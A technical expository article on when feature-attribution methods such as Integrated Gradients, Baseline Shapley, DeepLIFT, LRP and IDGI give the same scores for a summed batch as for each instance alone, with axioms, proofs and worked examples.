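# Batch decomposability of attribution methods

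## What do attribution methods compute, and what is a batch?

In machine learning, an attribution method is a rule for dividing a model's output among the features of its input. For example, a bank's model might predict an applicant's chance of repayment from their income, age and debts. An attribution method then scores each feature by how far it raised or lowered that prediction. People use these scores to find faults in a model or to give an applicant a reason for a refusal. Most of the theory concerns one output at a time, but batch decomposability matters when there are many. A method is batch decomposable if attributing the sum of many outputs returns the scores that each output would get alone. Some methods have this property and others don't, and one can prove which from a few definitions, a short list of axioms and three formulas.

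### Inputs, baselines and scores

An attribution method takes a function f, an input x with d features, and a baseline input b of the same form, and returns d scores, one per feature. The value of feature i is x(i), and Aᵢ(f, x, b) is the score that method A gives that feature. The input x is called the instance, such as one applicant, one image, or one patient's history. The function must return a single number, so if a model returns a score for each of ten classes, the analyst picks one class and explains its score.

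The baseline is needed because a method measures a contribution by comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, liken this to the way people assign blame, by considering what would have happened without the supposed cause. Their baseline is an all-black image for an image model and a vector of zeros for a text model. The choice of baseline changes the attributions, sometimes usefully. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider an applicant who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to do about it. A baseline with the same age as the applicant but a different education gives an explanation that puts no weight on age, which the applicant can't change.

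The running example is the function f(u, v) = u²v, with baseline (0, 0) and two instances, (1, 2) and (3, 1). Its outputs are 2 and 9 for the instances and 0 at the baseline.

### The axioms

Attribution methods are hard to test by experiment because the true scores are unknown. An odd score may be due to the model or the method. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore argued from axioms, conditions that any sensible method should meet. *CAUSE* (Zhang, Panum and colleagues, 2020), a paper on event sequences, restates four of these axioms in a form that suits proofs.

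Linearity concerns weighted sums of functions. For any functions f and g and any numbers p and q,

Aᵢ(p·f + q·g, x, b) = p·Aᵢ(f, x, b) + q·Aᵢ(g, x, b).

A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Under a linear method, the forest's scores are the averages of the trees' scores.

Completeness fixes the total. The scores add up to the change in output between baseline and instance:

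A₁(f, x, b) + … + A_d(f, x, b) = f(x) − f(b).

This matters most when the output is itself a meaningful quantity, such as an insurance premium, and the reader wants to know where all of it came from. Other names for the axiom are "efficiency" and "summation to delta".

Under the null player axiom, if f does not depend on feature i, then Aᵢ(f, x, b) = 0 for every x and b.

Implementation invariance rules out any influence from the way a programmer wrote the function down. If f(z) = g(z) for every input z, then A(f, x, b) = A(g, x, b). This may look too obvious to state, but well-known methods violate it. Write ReLU(z) for the larger of z and 0, a standard building block of neural networks. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks,

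ReLU(ReLU(u) − 1 − ReLU(v)) and ReLU(ReLU(u − 1) − ReLU(v)),

which return the same output for every u and v. DeepLIFT, a method that replaces derivatives inside the network with ratios of differences between instance and baseline, nonetheless scores them differently. At the instance (3, 1) with a zero baseline, its basic rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Both pairs add up to the correct output of 1, so a check on the total would not catch the discrepancy.

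Zhang and colleagues add a property they call fidelity-to-control, which gives no credit to a feature that equals its baseline value: if x(i) = b(i), then Aᵢ(f, x, b) = 0. Lundberg and Lee (2017) had earlier used a similar property, called "missingness", in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Fidelity-to-control is easy to confuse with the null player axiom, which gives no credit to a feature that the function does not depend on, whatever the instance. Suppose that f(u, v) = u²v, the instance is (1, 2) and the baseline is (0, 2). The function depends on v, so the null player axiom does not apply to v, but fidelity-to-control gives v zero because its value is the same in the instance and the baseline. Completeness then gives u the whole difference, f(1, 2) − f(0, 2) = 2.

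Zhang and colleagues needed this because their instances were histories of timed events, such as the diagnoses and prescriptions in a patient's record, and their baselines kept every time stamp but blanked out the type of each event. All the credit therefore went to the event types rather than the times.

### Gradients and the backward pass

The partial derivative ∂ᵢf(x) is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all d partial derivatives. For f(u, v) = u²v, the gradient is (2uv, u²), which equals (4, 1) at (1, 2).

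Neural network libraries compute these numbers without working out a formula for the whole model. They first run the model forward and store every intermediate result. For the instance (1, 2), they compute a = u² = 1 and then y = a·v = 2. The backward pass then retraces these steps from y. The derivative of y with respect to v is a = 1. The derivative of y with respect to a is v = 2, and the derivative of a with respect to u is 2u = 2, so by the chain rule the derivative of y with respect to u is 2 · 2 = 4. The result is again (4, 1).

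This procedure is efficient because one backward pass computes the full gradient of a single output number, however many inputs there are, whereas working forward takes one pass per input, according to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015). The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) states that computing the full gradient often takes 4 to 5 times as much computation as evaluating the function once. The library needs extra memory because it has to keep the stored values until the backward pass has used them. The backward pass starts from one number, which matters for what follows.

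### Three formulas

The cheapest of the three methods is gradient times input:

Aᵢ(f, x) = x(i) · ∂ᵢf(x).

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) traces gradient × input to an attempt to make the heatmaps that explain image models sharper. The method has a built-in baseline of zero. For the function u²v, it gives (1 · 4, 2 · 1) = (4, 2) at (1, 2), and (18, 9) at (3, 1), where the gradient is (6, 9). The totals are 6 and 27, three times the outputs, so the method is not complete. The factor is three because scaling both u and v by t multiplies u²v by t³. In general, if scaling all the inputs by t multiplies a function by tᵏ, the attributions add up to k times the output.

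Gradient times input can be complete even when f is not linear, though for most neural networks the scores will not add up to the output. For example, max(u, v) is not linear, but at (3, 1) its gradient is (1, 0), so the scores are (3, 0), which add up to the output of 3. Sarpong and Commey (2026) are therefore slightly too strict when they write in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that gradient times input is complete only when f is linear.

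Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, repairs this by averaging the gradient over the whole way from baseline to instance:

Aᵢ(f, x, b) = (x(i) − b(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(b + α(x − b)) dα.

As α runs from 0 to 1, the point b + α(x − b) moves in a straight line from b to x. For the instance (1, 2), this point is (α, 2α), where the gradient of u²v is (4α², α²). The average of α² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the average gradient is (4/3, 1/3). Multiplying by the changes in the features, 1 and 2, gives scores of (4/3, 2/3). For (3, 1), the gradient along the line is (6α², 9α²), its average is (2, 3), and the scores are (6, 3). In both cases the score for u is twice the score for v because u is squared in the function.

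Completeness holds by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The rate at which f changes along the line from b to x is the sum over features of (x(i) − b(i)) · ∂ᵢf, and integrating that rate gives f(x) − f(b).

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points, and each point requires a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value. They advise checking the total against completeness and increasing m if the total is off. For the input (1, 2), the true total is 2, and the scores add up to 2.15 with 20 points and 2.06 with 50 when the points are at 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. With a single point and a zero baseline, the approximation is gradient times input.

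The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the joint earnings of a team among the players. To apply it to a model, one has to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Sundararajan and Najmi's Baseline Shapley sets an absent feature to its baseline value. For a set S of features, let z(S) be the hybrid input that takes the features in S from x and the rest from b, and let s be the number of features in S. Then

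Aᵢ(f, x, b) = Σ s! (d − s − 1)! / d! · ( f(z(S ∪ {i})) − f(z(S)) ),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The weights look forbidding but have a plain meaning. Start at the baseline, switch the features one by one to their values in the instance, in random order, and note how much the output jumps when feature i switches. The Shapley value is the average jump over all orders.

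With two features there are two orders. For (1, 2), switching u first changes nothing, since 1² · 0 = 0, and switching v then raises the output from 0 to 2, so v is credited with the 2. In the other order, u is switched last and is credited with the 2. Averaging over the two orders gives (1, 1). The same reasoning for (3, 1) gives (4.5, 4.5). The square on u doesn't affect the split, because the feature switched last is credited with the whole output.

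| Method | Scores at (1, 2) | Total | Scores at (3, 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (4, 2) | 6 | (18, 9) | 27 |
| Integrated Gradients | (4/3, 2/3) | 2 | (6, 3) | 9 |
| Baseline Shapley | (1, 1) | 2 | (4.5, 4.5) | 9 |
| Output of f | | 2 | | 9 |

Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both satisfy all four axioms and fidelity-to-control, yet they differ on which feature mattered more, so the axioms do not single out one method. The name "Shapley" also covers more than one method. SHAP values, as Lundberg and Lee define them, average the model's output over the values that an absent feature tends to take given the features that are present. When features are correlated, this can give credit to a feature the model never uses. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, the model is y², a second feature x rises with y in the data, and x receives half the credit, about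 11 out of 22.5. This violates the null player axiom as a statement about f. Unless stated otherwise, "Shapley value" below means the baseline version.

The two complete methods also differ in how much computation they need. The exact Shapley formula evaluates f at 2^d hybrid inputs, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. The number of gradients Integrated Gradients computes does not grow directly with d, but the method requires a function with usable gradients, which a decision tree lacks.

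### From one instance to many

A batch is a set of instances that a model processes together. A batch of n instances with d features each is a table of n rows and d columns, and the model returns one output per row. Modern graphics processors take little longer to process a batch than a single row, so practitioners rarely run a model on one instance at a time.

Attribution does not fit this pattern directly, because it is defined for a function that returns one number and a batch produces n. Calling the method n times would solve this, but it can take too much computation. Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain a prediction at every event in their data, and they describe one call per event as "computationally prohibitive" for their largest dataset, which held 3,419,399 events. With the 50 gradient steps they used for most of their datasets, a million instances would take 50 million gradients.

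Adding the outputs would also produce a single number. In the running example, the two instances become one input with four features, (1, 2, 3, 1), and the output to explain is 2 + 9 = 11. A complete method must return four scores that add up to 11. Completeness does not guarantee that the first two scores add up to 2, or that they equal the 4/3 and 2/3 that Integrated Gradients gave the first instance on its own. Can an analyst with a million instances add up their outputs and explain them together, or must she explain them one at a time?

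## What does batch decomposability claim, and what guarantees it?

An analyst can explain a million instances through the sum of their outputs if her attribution method is batch decomposable. Take n instances x₁, …, xₙ with baselines b₁, …, bₙ. Write X for the instances laid end to end and B for the baselines laid end to end. The batch-summed model is the function

F(X) = f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ),

which takes n·d features and returns one number. A method A is batch decomposable if, for every function f and every choice of instances and baselines,

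A(F, X, B) = [A(f, x₁, b₁), …, A(f, xₙ, bₙ)].

The left side is the result of calling the method once on one long input, and the right side is the concatenated results of n separate calls. The two lists must agree in every entry.

In the running example, F(u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂) = u₁²v₁ + u₂²v₂, the input is (1, 2, 3, 1) and the baseline is all zeros. The average gradient of F on the straight line between them is (4/3, 1/3, 2, 3), which is the two instances' average gradients concatenated. Integrated Gradients therefore gives (4/3, 2/3, 6, 3), the same scores the instances get when attributed separately. Neither instance affects the other's scores because each partial derivative of F depends only on variables from its own instance. For example, the derivative with respect to u₁ is 2u₁v₁, which contains neither u₂ nor v₂.

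Batch decomposability doesn't show whether a method's scores are good, because it only requires the method's batch scores to match its own separate scores. Gradient times input gives (4, 2, 18, 9) on the same batch, which again matches the separate scores, but these add up to 33 while the output is 11.

### The looser definition in CAUSE

Zhang and colleagues gave a weaker definition of "batchability". It requires that, for any f and any n instances with their baselines, some function F on the batch satisfies the equation above. F need not be the sum. Because F is chosen after f, the instances and the baselines, it can differ from batch to batch and can even be built from the answers.

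Building it that way is easy. Suppose the analyst already has the separate scores. For feature j of instance k, she sets the weight

cₖⱼ = Aⱼ(f, xₖ, bₖ) / (xₖ(j) − bₖ(j)),

or zero if the feature equals its baseline value. She then lets F be the linear function that multiplies every feature in the batch by its weight and adds up the results. For Integrated Gradients on the running example, this gives

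F(u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂) = (4/3)u₁ + (1/3)v₁ + 2u₂ + 3v₂.

Four properties guarantee that this F works. By linearity, the scores of F are the weighted sum of the scores of n·d functions, each of which returns one feature. Under each function, every other feature scores zero by the null player axiom, so the returned feature's score is the whole change, xₖ(j) − bₖ(j), by completeness. Multiplying this score by the weight cancels the weight's denominator and leaves Aⱼ(f, xₖ, bₖ), as required. Where a feature equals its baseline value, its separate score is zero by fidelity-to-control, and its score under F is also zero by the null player axiom.

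This F satisfies the definition, but it is useless in practice because finding the weights takes the n calls that batching was supposed to avoid. Every method with those four properties therefore satisfies Zhang and colleagues' definition of batchability, including Baseline Shapley, which they cite as a method without it.

The definition excludes very few methods. It does exclude a method that always rescales its scores to add up to 1. Its scores on the batch add up to 1, while the separate scores add up to n, so no choice of F can make them agree.

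In the proposition that follows the definition, Zhang and colleagues state that the plain sum of the outputs works for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. This claim is useful because an analyst can write down the sum without knowing any of the answers, and the sum is the same function whatever the instances are. Their algorithm also uses the sum, so the loose wording does not undermine their results.

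The word "batchability" does not seem to have spread, as searches for it lead only to Zhang and colleagues. Later work on event sequences discusses other parts of their paper. The survey *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023) explains how they use attributions to infer which types of event influence which others. *TNPAR* (2023) cites the paper as an example of a neural method that makes no specific assumption about how the events arise, and *Learning Granger Causality from Instance-wise Self-attentive Hawkes Processes* (2024) compares its method with CAUSE. The same idea may be in use under another name, and one part of the proof below certainly predates 2020.

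### A proof in three steps

Zhang and colleagues prove the sum form for Integrated Gradients directly from its formula. An argument from axioms covers more methods, but it requires a condition that is missing from the usual lists of axioms.

The condition comes from cooperative game theory, where players correspond to the features of a model. A null player is one who adds nothing to any group of players. *Null players out* (1999) studies what follows if removing such a player leaves everyone else's payoff unchanged. An attribution method has the null player out property if, whenever f does not depend on feature i, the remaining features keep their scores after feature i is deleted from the function, the instance and the baseline and the remaining features are renumbered.

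Null player out differs from the null player axiom. The function f(u, v, w) = u²v does not depend on w, and at u = 1 and v = 2 its output is 2. The null player axiom gives w a score of zero but does not restrict how u and v share the output of 2, so it allows both (4/3, 2/3, 0) and (1, 1, 0). Null player out requires u and v to get the same scores as they get when w is removed from the function's inputs.

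To prove that a method is batch decomposable, let gₖ be the function that takes the whole batch X but returns only the output for instance k, so gₖ(X) = f(xₖ). The batch-summed model is then g₁ + … + gₙ.

Linearity separates the terms:

A(F, X, B) = A(g₁, X, B) + … + A(gₙ, X, B).

In the running example, this splits the four scores into those for u₁²v₁ and those for u₂²v₂, each still a function of four features.

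The null player axiom then removes the influence of other instances. When m ≠ k, the function gₘ does not depend on the features of instance k, so their scores under gₘ are zero. The scores of instance k in the batch are therefore its scores under gₖ alone. For Integrated Gradients, the two terms contribute (4/3, 2/3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 6, 3).

The last step of the proof uses null player out. Since gₖ uses none of the other instances' features, deleting them one at a time leaves the scores of instance k unchanged. What remains is f with instance xₖ and baseline bₖ, so the scores are A(f, xₖ, bₖ).

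Integrated Gradients meets all three conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove the first two in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. The first holds because differentiation and integration are both linear, and the second because the derivative with respect to an unused feature is zero everywhere. The third, null player out, holds because deleting an unused feature changes neither the other partial derivatives nor the path the other features take from baseline to instance.

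A complete method that satisfies null player out also satisfies the null player axiom. Deleting an unused feature changes neither the total nor the other scores, so the deleted feature must have had a score of zero. According to *Weighted nucleoli*, another game theory paper, the same implication holds for any rule that returns a single list of payoffs and distributes the full total. Linearity, completeness and null player out are therefore enough to guarantee batch decomposability.

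A method that satisfies linearity and the null player axiom is batch decomposable if and only if it also satisfies null player out. For such a method, the batch scores of instance k are its scores under gₖ, so batch decomposability requires that deleting all the other instances from gₖ leaves those scores unchanged. This requirement is equivalent to null player out, though it looks weaker because null player out concerns the deletion of a single feature.

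To see this, let f be a function of u, v and w that does not depend on w, and let h be the same function of u and v only. Two instances of f make a batch of six features, as do three instances of h. The analyst can choose the other instances so that the two batches contain the same six numbers in the same order. In both batches, the term for the first instance is the same six-feature function, because it depends only on the first two features. If the method is batch decomposable, u and v get the same scores under this six-feature function as under f, and likewise for h. So their scores under f and h are equal, as null player out requires. For d features, the argument uses batches of d(d − 1) features. It holds for an unused feature in any position if the method's scores do not depend on the order of the features.

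### Why the usual axioms do not suffice

Linearity, completeness and the other axioms don't guarantee batch decomposability on their own. Each of them concerns functions with the same number of features, while batch decomposability compares the scores of a function of n·d features with those of a function of d features. Zhang and colleagues state their axioms for functions of d features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also fix the number of inputs, and Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, state the game theory versions for one fixed set of players.

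A hybrid method illustrates this gap by using Integrated Gradients when the function has one or two features and Baseline Shapley when it has more. For any given number of features, the hybrid is identical to one of these methods, both of which satisfy all four axioms and fidelity-to-control, so it satisfies them too. But its attributions are (4/3, 2/3) and (6, 3) when it explains the two instances separately, and (1, 1, 4.5, 4.5) when it explains the sum of their outputs.

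Nobody would use this hybrid, but a recently published method behaves in much the same way. *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)* (Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen, 2026) introduces Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley to get scores like those of Baseline Shapley for images, where computing the exact values is infeasible. The method switches features from baseline to instance in random order, m at a time. At each step, it uses Integrated Gradients to divide the change in output among the switched features, and it then averages the results over all orders. It is identical to Baseline Shapley when m = 1 and to Integrated Gradients when m equals the number of features. The paper proves that the method satisfies eight axioms for every positive m, including linearity, completeness and the null player axiom.

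In the running example, a single instance has two features, so with m fixed at 2, both switch in the same step and the scores are those of Integrated Gradients. The batch has four features. The chance that u₁ and v₁ switch together is 1/3, in which case they get (4/3, 2/3). Otherwise one switches before the other, and they get (1, 1) on average. The overall average is (10/9, 8/9) for the first instance and, by the same calculation, (5, 4) for the second.

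| Method | Two separate calls | One call on the batch-summed model |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (4/3, 2/3) and (6, 3) | (4/3, 2/3, 6, 3) |
| Baseline Shapley | (1, 1) and (4.5, 4.5) | (1, 1, 4.5, 4.5) |
| Hybrid | (4/3, 2/3) and (6, 3) | (1, 1, 4.5, 4.5) |
| Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, m = 2 | (4/3, 2/3) and (6, 3) | (10/9, 8/9, 5, 4) |

The scores also depend on the size of the batch, so the same applicant would get different explanations in batches of different sizes. With n instances of two features each, u₁ and v₁ switch together with probability 1/(2n − 1), so the score of u₁ is 1 + 1/(3(2n − 1)). This is 1.33 for one instance, 1.11 for two and 1.02 for ten.

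Increasing m in proportion to the batch does not help in general. Suppose each instance has four features and m is 2. Two features of the same instance switch together with probability 1/3. If the analyst combines two such instances and doubles m to 4, the probability becomes 3/7.

Checking the totals would not reveal any of this, because in every row of the table the first instance's batch scores add up to 2 and the second's to 9. Linearity and the null player axiom reduce the batch scores of instance k to its scores under gₖ, and completeness makes those add up to f(xₖ) − f(bₖ). The usual axioms therefore guarantee that each instance gets the right total, but without the null player out axiom they do not guarantee that the total is divided correctly among its features, unless the instance has only one feature.

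Path methods give a geometric view of which methods pass. They integrate the gradient along a path from baseline to instance, which need not be straight. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restate a theorem for functions that equal their own Taylor series near every point: a method satisfies linearity, completeness, the null player axiom and one further axiom exactly when it is an average of path methods whose paths never reverse direction in any feature. The further axiom rules out negative scores when the output never falls on the way from baseline to instance. Integrated Gradients uses one straight path. Baseline Shapley averages over paths that change one feature at a time.

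Batch decomposability depends on how the paths for four features relate to the paths for two, which the theorem does not address. The scores under gₖ depend only on how the features of instance k move, so it is enough that these features move in the batch as they would alone. A straight path through four dimensions is also straight in u₁ and v₁. A random order of four features puts u₁ before v₁ half the time, just as a random order of two does. The condition fails when features move two at a time, because u₁ and v₁ then always move together when the instance is alone but only sometimes in the batch.

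A similar case arises with semivalues in game theory. A semivalue is a weighted average of a player's marginal contributions, with weights that depend on the size of the group the player joins and possibly on the number of players in the game. The Banzhaf value, for example, weights all groups of the other players equally. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, point out that using the Shapley value for games with an odd number of players and the Banzhaf value for games with an even number still gives a valid semivalue. Researchers often add the null player out axiom to exclude such mixtures, and Kępczyński and Skibski call the semivalues that satisfy it "consistent".

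This mixture would be awkward to test as an attribution method. Let f(u, v, w) = uvw, with every instance equal to (1, 1, 1) and every baseline zero. A single instance has three features, so the method uses the Shapley value and gives each feature 1/3. A batch of two has six features, so the method uses the Banzhaf value. A feature then raises the output only if the other two features of its instance are already present, which is true of a quarter of the possible groups of other features, so its score is 1/4. A batch of three has nine features, so the score is 1/3 again, and an analyst who tested only batches of three would wrongly conclude that the method decomposes.

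The choice of test function matters just as much. The hybrid passes on f(u, v) = uv, because Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both give (1, 1) at (1, 2). *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) shows that these two methods, under their older names of Aumann-Shapley and Shapley-Shubik, agree if and only if the function is a multilinear function, in which no variable has a power above one in any term, plus a sum of functions of one variable each. The square in u²v puts it outside this class, so the hybrid can fail on it.

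The axioms do suffice within the class. Sun and Sundararajan prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies five axioms there: the null player axiom, additivity, independence from how the features are labelled, independence from their units and zero points, and a rule that a feature cannot get a negative score for rising if the output never falls when it rises. If f belongs to the class, so does the batch-summed model. Any method that satisfies the five axioms must therefore agree with Integrated Gradients on both models, and since Integrated Gradients is batch decomposable, the method also decomposes for that f. A linear regression with added products of features is in the class, but a neural network generally isn't.

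### Decomposition without linearity

Linearity helps guarantee batch decomposability, but a method can be batch decomposable without being linear. One example is the method that scores each feature by the absolute value of its partial derivative, |∂ᵢf(x)|. It is not linear because u²v and −u²v both get scores of (4, 1) at (1, 2), while their sum, the zero function, gets (0, 0) rather than (8, 2). The method is still batch decomposable because the derivative of F with respect to a feature of instance k equals the derivative of f with respect to that feature at xₖ, so the absolute values are equal too. In the running example, the scores are (4, 1, 6, 9) whether the instances are attributed together or separately.

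The proof works without linearity, as long as adding a function that does not depend on feature i leaves the score of feature i unchanged. In a batch-summed model, the outputs of the other instances are such functions, so one can drop them and apply null player out directly. Linearity and the null player axiom together imply this weaker condition, and absolute gradients satisfy it without being linear.

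For methods that aren't linear, even null player out is unnecessary for batch decomposability. Suppose a method uses Integrated Gradients when the function depends on all its features, and Baseline Shapley when at least one feature is unused. The batch-summed model has an unused feature exactly when f does, so the method applies the same rule to the batch as to each instance. It decomposes because both rules do. But it violates null player out, because it gives u and v scores of (1, 1) when u²v has an unused third feature, and (4/3, 2/3) once that feature is removed.

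Processing the scores afterwards can also preserve or destroy the property. Taking absolute values or squares preserves it, because each new score depends on only one old score. Dividing all the scores by the largest one in the batch can destroy it. In the running example, Integrated Gradients gives (4/3, 2/3) and (6, 3), and dividing each instance's scores by the largest score in that instance turns both into (1, 1/2). Dividing by the largest score in the whole batch instead gives (2/9, 1/9, 1, 1/2), which makes the features of the first instance look unimportant only because the second instance has a larger output. An analyst can avoid this by splitting the scores by instance before rescaling them.

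## Which gradient-based methods have the property?

The three-step argument shows that Integrated Gradients is batch decomposable. Zhang and colleagues prove the same result directly from the formula, and their proof is easier to adapt to other methods. Let Z = (z₁, …, zₙ) be any point on the path from B to X. Only one term of F, f(zₖ), contains the features of instance k, so the gradient of F is the n separate gradients laid end to end:

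∇F(Z) = [∇f(z₁), …, ∇f(zₙ)].

The straight path from B to X passes through B + α(X − B), and the part of this point that belongs to instance k is bₖ + α(xₖ − bₖ). Instance k would be at the same place on its own path. Its scores in the batch are therefore

(xₖ − bₖ) · ∫₀¹ ∇f(bₖ + α(xₖ − bₖ)) dα,

where the dot multiplies feature by feature. This is the formula for Integrated Gradients on instance k alone.

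Zhang and colleagues make two slips in their appendix, neither of which affects the result. They drop an index on x inside the gradient, and they say DeepLIFT satisfies all four axioms, although according to the proposition they are proving, it lacks implementation invariance.

The proof also covers the approximation with m points because every instance uses the same values of α, so batching adds no further error.

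One can judge another gradient-based method by checking the same two steps. The points where the method takes gradients and every factor that multiplies those gradients must depend on only a single instance.

### Gradients, noise and pooling

Plain gradients and gradient times input clearly have the property. Both compute the gradient only at the instance itself, and gradient times input then multiplies it by the instance's own features.

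*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) describes SmoothGrad as averaging the scores of many copies of an input, each with Gaussian noise added. For any one noise draw, the score is an ordinary gradient at a shifted point. If the noise for the instance (1, 2) is (0.5, −0.5), the gradient of u²v at (1.5, 1.5) is (4.5, 2.25), whatever else is in the batch. SmoothGrad is therefore batch decomposable if each instance gets the same noise in the batch as it gets alone. If the noise is drawn again for each run, the two scores agree only on average.

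Fixing the random seed does not guarantee that an instance gets the same noise in a batch as it does alone. If one generator fills a batch of two, the second instance gets different numbers than it would by itself. If the program sets the noise level from the range of input values, it must also compute that range separately for each instance.

Grad-CAM scores regions of an image and, according to Ancona and colleagues, applies only to convolutional networks. An internal layer of such a network holds several maps, each of which records where some pattern appears in the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by the gradient of the output averaged over all positions in that map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. The gradients split by instance as before, so the method decomposes if each average covers only one image. If a map's average gradient were 2 in one image and −2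 in another, averaging over both images would give the map a weight of zero and remove it from the first image's explanation.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT does not use true gradients, so the proof for Integrated Gradients does not apply to it directly. Ancona and colleagues supply the missing link. A neural network alternates linear steps, which compute weighted sums, with nonlinear functions such as ReLU. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to a feature is a sum over all routes through the network from that feature to the output. Each route contributes the product of the weights and of the nonlinear functions' derivatives along it. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT's basic rule uses the same sum, but replaces each of those derivatives with the ratio

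(r(z) − r(z̄)) / (z − z̄),

where r is the nonlinear function, z is the number that enters it for the instance, and z̄ is the number that enters it for the baseline. The score of feature i is this modified derivative times x(i) − b(i).

The batch-summed model is a network made up of n copies of the original network and one unit that adds their outputs. Every path from a feature of instance k to the sum runs through copy k, where z and z̄ are the same as when the instance is alone. The final unit gives each copy a weight of 1 and applies no nonlinearity, so the product along each path and the resulting scores are unchanged.

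An example is the network ReLU(ReLU(u) − 1 − ReLU(v)) with a zero baseline. The outer ReLU's input is 1 at the instance (3, 1) and −1 at the baseline, so its ratio is (1 − 0)/(1 + 1) = 1/2 and the scores are (1.5, −0.5). At (4, 1), the ratio is 2/3 and the scores are (8/3, −2/3). The scores for a batch of the two instances are (1.5, −0.5, 8/3, −2/3).

DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, so the result requires the network inside the batch to be identical to the one outside it, not just to compute the same function.

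Zhang and colleagues suggest DeepLIFT as an alternative to Integrated Gradients in their algorithm. DeepLIFT is batch decomposable, but it may not be complete for their model, which contains a gated recurrent unit that multiplies internal signals together. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT is not complete for networks that do this. Their example is ReLU(u − 1) · ReLU(v). At (2, 1) the output is 1, but DeepLIFT's modified gradient gives scores of (1, 1), which add up to 2. A batch of two such instances gets scores of (1, 1, 1, 1), so DeepLIFT decomposes even where its scores have the wrong total.

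### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the network. It treats the output's value as an amount of "relevance" and, at each unit, divides that unit's relevance among the units that feed into it. Under the epsilon rule, a unit that contributes c to a total of C receives the fraction c / (C + ε · sign(C)) of the relevance, where the small number ε keeps the denominator away from zero.

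The final addition can change the attributions LRP produces. Suppose that two instances have outputs of 2 and −1, so the batch-summed model returns 1. If LRP starts from this sum, the starting relevance is 1. With ε = 0.25, the first instance receives 2/1.25 = 1.6 and the second receives −1/1.25 = −0.8, whereas they would start with 2 and −1 if each were explained alone. In versions of LRP that pass relevance only to positive contributions, the first instance receives 1 and the second receives nothing, so all the second instance's features score zero.

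The epsilon rule multiplies every score in the batch by |S| / (|S| + ε), where S is the sum of the outputs. Because ε is normally very small, the error is usually negligible, but it grows when the outputs nearly cancel. With ε = 0.01 and outputs of 2 and −1.99, every score is half what it should be.

Starting the backward pass from each instance's own output avoids both errors. The analyst leaves out the addition and starts a single backward pass with a relevance of 2 at the first copy's output and −1 at the second's. Since the copies are separate, their relevances never mix.

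Ancona and colleagues' published implementation avoids the problem in another way. They show that the epsilon rule amounts to multiplying the input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio r(z)/z replaces each derivative. Their code adds ε only at the nonlinear functions, so the final addition passes on a multiplier of 1, as in DeepLIFT. Whether LRP decomposes when started from the sum therefore depends on the rule and on where the code adds ε.

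### Weights that depend on the whole batch

Several descendants of Integrated Gradients keep the straight path but weight the gradients along it. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, start from the fact that a small movement at right angles to the gradient does not change the output. They regard the scores that Integrated Gradients assigns to such movement as noise, and keep only the movement along the gradient. On each short step of the path, feature i gets

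gᵢ² · Δ / (g₁² + … + g_d²),

where g is the gradient and Δ is the change in output during the step. The scores still add up to the right total, but in a batch both Δ and the denominator cover all the instances.

If f(u) = u and the baseline is zero, instances 1 and 3 score 1 and 3 when attributed separately. In a batch, the gradient is (1, 1) and the total output rises by 4, so each instance gets 1 · 4/2 = 2. With instances 3 and −1, the total is 2 and each gets 1, so the second score is positive although that instance's output is negative.

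The running example shows the same effect. IDGI gives (1.88, 0.12) and (2.77, 6.23) for the two instances separately, but (1.31, 0.08, 2.96, 6.65) for the batch. The first instance's scores in the batch add up to 1.40, although its output is 2. Checking each instance's total would expose this failure, but not the failures of methods that satisfy linearity, the null player axiom and completeness.

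Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI is not linear. They consider this a minor limitation, since in practice people want to explain complex nonlinear models, not weighted sums of models. That is reasonable when explaining one instance at a time, but the batch-summed model is a sum of models, so anyone who applies IDGI to it needs linearity.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a family of methods that divide each change in output among the features using weights that depend only on the gradient and add up to 1. IDGI is the member whose weights are proportional to gᵢ². No other member has the property either. When f(u) = u, as before, and the instances are 1 and 3, the first must get 1/4 of the total. If the instances are 3 and 1, the first must get 3/4. The gradient is (1, 1) in both cases, so the weights are the same and at least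 one set of scores is wrong.

This argument does not apply to Integrated Gradients, because its weights also depend on how far each feature moves. On a short step, feature i gets a share of Δ proportional to gᵢ times its movement. These products add up to Δ, so the denominator cancels and the score does not depend on the other instances. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* equates Integrated Gradients only "approximately" with weights proportional to gᵢ. The approximation matters here because those weights would give the instances 1 and 3 equal scores of 2.

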